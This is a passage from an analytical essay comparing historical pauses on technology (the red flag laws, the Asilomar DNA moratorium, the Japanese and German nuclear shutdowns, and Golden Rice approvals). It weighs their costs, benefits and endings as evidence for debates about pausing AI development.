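| Britain's Locomotive Acts | Damaged roads, frightened horses | 1861–1896 | Parliament exempted light vehicles |
| Moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments | New diseases | 1974–1975 | Safety rules replaced it, and regulators later relaxed them |
| Japan's reactor shutdown | Another meltdown | From 2011 | Reactors restarted one by one under new standards |
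| Germany's nuclear phase-out | A meltdown, nuclear waste | From 2011 | The last reactors closed in 2023 |
| Approval rules for Golden Rice | Harm to health or the environment | From about 2000 | The Philippines approved it in 2021, and a court revoked the permit in 2024 |

### The red flag law

Parliament wrote the Locomotive Acts for steam engines that weighed many tons. From 1865, each vehicle needed a crew of at least three, one of whom walked 60 yards ahead with a red flag to warn riders and help them with their horses. The speed limits were 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns, according to *1865 Locomotive Act* (Grace's Guide). The rules protected people who travelled by horse but also suited businesses that competed with steam. Marsden (2015) writes in *Rhodri Marsden's Interesting Objects* that carriage operators and railways had lobbied intensely for the 1865 Act.

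The Acts covered any mechanically powered vehicle, so they also applied to the light petrol car, which nobody had foreseen. The Buchanan Report's *The growth of motor traffic* (1963) dates the first car on British roads to 1888, when somebody imported a Benz three-wheeler. By then Parliament had relaxed the flag rule, but an attendant still had to walk in front. Motor Sport's *Red flag* (1993) reports that an early Benz driver, a Mr Arnold, paid over £4 for breaking these rules, only 8 shillings of it in fines and the rest in legal costs.

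Marsden quotes the popular claim that the 1865 Act stopped innovation in powered road transport for over a quarter of a century. The Buchanan Report puts the delay to the car at "a few years". The economic historian Foreman-Peck argues in *'Technological Lock-in' and the Power Source for the Motor Car* that the Acts markedly reduced the incentive to invent in Britain. Few entrepreneurs would develop a product for a market that the law had closed, and their foreign rivals would be ahead by the time it opened.

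His own figures suggest that the damage did not last. In Britain, 334 car makers entered the business between 1895 and 1904, compared with 322 in France, 94 in Germany and 630 in the United States. The number of new British makers of petrol cars peaked in 1901, only five years after Parliament changed the law and the same year as in France and Germany. Germany had invented the petrol car and had no comparable restriction, yet it had the fewest new makers of the four countries. Customers and good roads probably mattered more than the law. Britain also had cheap coal and excellent steam engines, which gave its engineers less reason to work on petrol ones.

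The claim of a quarter-century delay is therefore weak. For most of that time there was no practical petrol car to hold back, and Foreman-Peck notes that light steam cars became possible only when makers switched to liquid fuel. The law may have delayed motoring by up to eight years, from the first imported Benz to 1896. Nobody has measured the losses from this delay. Any delay also postponed road deaths, so it is unclear whether the law saved or lost lives overall.

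Parliament changed the law quickly once people campaigned against it. In 1896 it exempted vehicles under three tons and set a new limit of 14 miles an hour, which local authorities could lower. The rule had outlasted its original purpose partly because there were no car makers yet to object to it.

### The moratorium on recombinant DNA

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. One kind would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would have put DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause tumours, into bacteria. Many laboratories used *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut, and Berg's group feared that an altered strain might escape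 and spread.

The moratorium had no legal force, but as far as anyone knows, researchers obeyed it. Few laboratories could do the experiments at the time, most of them depended on public grants, and no industry stood to lose money.

About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide what should follow. They agreed to end the general pause and match precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. Harmless work would need only ordinary laboratory practice, riskier work would need sealed rooms, and the most dangerous experiments would have to wait. They also asked for bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and researchers soon bred a strain of *E. coli* that needed nutrients missing from the human gut. In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these principles into detailed guidelines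 that bound the researchers it funded.

The guidelines gave researchers time to test whether the feared danger was real. At the NIH, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin inserted the DNA of a mouse virus into *E. coli* under the strictest containment. Mice that ate the bacteria did not become infected. Even when injected, viral DNA from the bacteria was far less infectious than the virus. The NIH relaxed its rules in 1979 and several times afterwards, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed few special precautions.

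No one has estimated the money or lives lost, but the loss was probably small. Genentech and its partners made human insulin in bacteria in 1978, and American regulators approved it as a drug in 1982. The rules did slow some competitors. A Harvard group that wanted to use the natural human gene had to fly to a military laboratory in England that had the necessary containment, and its experiment failed. James Watson later regretted signing the 1974 letter because he thought the danger was imaginary.

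The scientists who set the rules also wanted to resume their work, and the conference left out most of the public. In July 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard, imposed its own moratorium on the riskier experiments. A board of residents, given a defined question and limited time, reached much the same conclusion as the scientists. It recommended that the work go ahead with extra safeguards, and the city lifted its moratorium in February 1977.

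### Japan's reactors and the price of heating

In March 2011 a tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station. Over the next 14 months, every other reactor in Japan shut down. Two ran again for about a year from mid-2012, but lasting restarts began only in August 2015, after a new regulator had set stricter earthquake and tsunami standards.

Power companies burned imported fossil fuels instead, which made electricity more expensive. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, examined whether people died because they heated their homes less. They compared regions that had depended on nuclear power to different degrees. Between January 2011 and December 2014, household electricity prices rose by 38 percent in the Tokyo region, but by only 15 percent in Chugoku, where reactors had supplied 3 percent of the power.

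Neidell and colleagues combined these prices with monthly deaths, household spending and temperatures in Japan's 21 largest cities. They compared each city with itself in the same month of other years. Households used less electricity one to two months after a price rise, with the largest cuts in winter, and very cold weather then killed more people than before. Most of Japan heats mainly with air conditioners, so electricity prices affect how warm people keep their homes.

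They estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014. The cities have 28 percent of Japan's population, so the national total would be about 4,600 if people elsewhere responded the same way. They compared their estimate with 1,232 deaths from the evacuation around Fukushima and a projected 130 from radiation, and concluded that ending nuclear production had done more harm than good.

Closing the other reactors could not undo the accident, so a government has to weigh the extra deaths against the accidents that the closures prevented. To prevent as many deaths as they caused, the closures would have had to avert more than three accidents as deadly as Fukushima within four years. That seems unlikely, though the country had just learned that its protection against tsunamis was inadequate. The abstract of the version published in the *Journal of Health Economics* in 2021 omits the earlier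 claim that the shutdown killed more people than the accident, but keeps the finding that higher electricity prices increased deaths in cold weather.

World oil prices were also high in 2012, so the shutdown caused only part of the price rise. Comparing regions partly corrects for this. But the estimate covers only the effect of higher electricity prices and leaves out deaths from the smoke of burning more fossil fuel.

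### German coal

Air pollution is the main harm from Germany's reactor closures. Germany had planned since about 2000 to close its reactors by 2022, but in 2010 the government extended their lives into the 2030s. Days after the Fukushima accident, it suspended the extension and took eight older reactors offline for testing. In May 2011 the official Reactor Safety Commission reported that German plants were better protected against floods and power failures than Fukushima had been. The government still closed the eight permanently and returned to the 2022 deadline, which it later extended by a few months because of the war in Ukraine.

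In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) studied the ten reactors that closed between 2011 and 2017. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly records of demand, weather, fuel prices and power plant output, then used it to predict how much each plant would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. Because the method works plant by plant, it also shows where the extra air pollution went and how many people lived nearby.

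The reactors would have supplied about 53 terawatt-hours a year. Winters's *The Unintended Consequences* reports that coal replaced about 35 of these and gas about 8, while Germany exported about 10 less to its neighbours. Pollution from power plants caused about 8,550 deaths a year, compared with 7,410 without the phase-out. Hard coal accounts for almost four fifths of the difference, partly because its plants increased their output most. Solar and wind power grew quickly in these years, but the model assumes that they would have grown just as much with the reactors open.

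Toulouse School of Economics' *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* (2020) explains how Jarvis and colleagues arrive at a total cost of $12 billion a year. They value each of roughly 1,100 extra deaths at $7.9 million, which gives $8.7 billion. Extra carbon dioxide adds $1.8 billion, and higher electricity costs add $1.6 billion. The benefit from fewer accidents and less waste is about $3 for each megawatt-hour the reactors no longer produce, or

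53 million × $3 = $159 million a year.

Even if the government had ignored carbon and electricity prices, it would have had to value a life at less than about $145,000 for the benefit to outweigh the deaths.

The published version of the study, *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, 2022), lowers the estimated cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year. Most of it still comes from deaths caused by air pollution. The study still concludes that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the danger of an accident for the phase-out to look worthwhile.

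Later estimates differ widely, but all imply that thousands of people died. The preprint *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* puts total avoidable deaths at 5,800. WePlanet's *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026) puts them at 24,000, but WePlanet is a pro-nuclear campaign group. The totals cover different periods and use different assumptions about how deadly pollution is and what would have replaced the coal.

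In a 2015 survey, 81 percent of Germans nevertheless supported the policy. The Toulouse School of Economics attributes this to how the deaths are spread out. A meltdown happens in one place and is televised, whereas nobody can tell which patients with lung disease would have lived if a coal plant had run less. If slowing AI delayed new medicines, the victims would be just as hard to identify, and politicians would have little reason to count them.

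### Golden Rice and the reasons for delay

Golden Rice is genetically modified to produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills young children in poor countries. Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer presented the first version in 2000. Like other genetically modified crops, it needed official approval before farmers could grow it, and campaigners such as Greenpeace opposed it.

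In "The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition" (2014), the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that the delay in approving Golden Rice had led to the loss of about 1.4 million life years in India over a decade. Approval is hard to reverse once farmers have planted a crop, so a government that expects to learn more has a reason to wait even if the crop looks beneficial. Even allowing for this, Wesseler and Zilberman calculated that the government's perceived costs must have been at least $199 million a year to justify the delay. They interpret this sum as a measure of the opponents' political power.

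The calculation works only if India had a finished crop to approve. The first Golden Rice contained at most 1.6 micrograms of carotenoids per gram. A version with up to 37 micrograms followed in 2005, but it was not until 2009 that a feeding trial with American adults showed that the body converts its beta-carotene to vitamin A efficiently. Glenn Stone and Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that activists had not been the main obstacle, because plant breeders had still not produced a Golden Rice that yielded as well as the varieties farmers already grew. Indian researchers (Bollinedi and colleagues, 2017) then reported that breeding one version into Swarna, a popular Indian variety, produced stunted, pale plants because the inserted DNA had disrupted a gene needed for normal growth.

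In *Nature* in 2010, Potrykus held the rules responsible for the death and blindness of thousands of children and mothers. His side can also blame them for the poor yields. Regulators assess each inserted piece of DNA separately, at great expense, so developers had to choose one early and had few alternatives when it failed. Under looser rules, they might have tested many in the field and dropped the bad ones sooner.

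Nobody has separated the two causes convincingly. If, for illustration, the losses were spread evenly over the decade and breeders would have had a usable rice for only the last two years, the law would be responsible for about 280,000 lost life years instead of 1.4 million. The benefit also depends on how many people would have eaten the rice and whether vitamin capsules would have reached the same children.

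The Philippines approved Golden Rice for planting in 2021, but an appeals court revoked the permit in April 2024, citing a lack of scientific certainty about its safety. This restriction has lasted so long because lifting it requires such certainty. Researchers can answer a specific question, such as how much vitamin A a child absorbs, but no experiment can rule out every possible harm.

### Why some pauses ended and others did not

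The moratorium on recombinant DNA had the clearest ending. It covered named experiments, its organisers had already planned a meeting to decide what came next, and the rules that followed depended on questions that scientists could answer in the laboratory. Regulators loosened those rules as evidence arrived, which resembles the adjustable cap that Koh and Sanguanmoo favour for risky technologies.

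When Germany paused some of its nuclear reactors, the government ordered a safety review, received fairly reassuring results and closed the reactors anyway. It may have been right to consider more than the engineering, but the review could not end the pause because nobody had agreed beforehand which findings would let the reactors restart. Japan did set conditions for a restart, but its shutdown still lasted years because regulators had to write the standards and then check each reactor, and courts and local governments could block a restart.

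The pause in Sanders and Casar's bill would end when a new department has its rules in place. That endpoint is definite but administrative, so the department could reach it without anyone having learned how to control a more capable system. A hostile Congress could also prevent the department from finishing by denying it staff. The NIH issued its guidelines 16 months after Asilomar, but that is an optimistic precedent because the agency already existed and was writing for a few hundred laboratories.

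Luck may also explain much of why the Asilomar pause ended so smoothly. The experiments turned out to be safe, which made it easy to relax the rules. If the mice had fallen ill, the restrictions would have continued, and historians might now cite Asilomar as a pause that rightly became permanent.

### Disasters that do not happen

The deaths and higher electricity bills that a restriction causes show up in records, but a disaster it prevents does not. Suppose a group of reactors has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 100,000 people. Closing them saves an average of 100 lives a year. But the reactors would have had a 99 percent chance of running for ten years without an accident, so from the records, closing them would almost certainly appear to have saved nobody. This is why Jarvis and colleagues could estimate the cost of the phase-out from hourly data but had to take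 its benefit from other people's calculations of accident risk.

Researchers can sometimes estimate the harm a delay prevented by looking at countries that did not delay. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide until its maker supplied better evidence of safety. Other countries had already allowed it, and more than 10,000 children worldwide were born with severe malformations, very few of them American. This comparison is possible because the drug harmed only the families of people who took it. Extinction would allow no such comparison, because a disaster that began in one country would also kill everyone in the countries that had been careful.

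The size of the feared disaster also limits what the nuclear studies can say about AI. About 1,100 deaths a year is a terrible price for avoiding a small chance of a regional accident. If a restriction with the same toll lowered the yearly chance of human extinction, it would save more lives than it cost as soon as the reduction exceeded

1,100 / 8.2 billion,

or about 1 in 7 million. This counts only people now alive. Whether a slowdown of AI would achieve even that reduction is a question that no study of coal smoke can answer.

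Few of the people who built cars, reactors or Golden Rice thought their products might end humanity. Berg's group feared new diseases, but unlike many AI researchers today, its members did not estimate the chance of extinction. Past fears turned out to be exaggerated, but because of these differences, that is weak evidence about AI. It does show that experts who pause their own work can be wrong about the danger.

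These cases are also a poor sample of all restrictions. Economists studied the nuclear closures because they were sudden and large and the data were good. Golden Rice attracted attention as a symbol in a wider fight over genetic engineering. Researchers have much less to measure when a restriction prevents a harm, so a fuller sample would probably make restrictions look better than most of these cases do.
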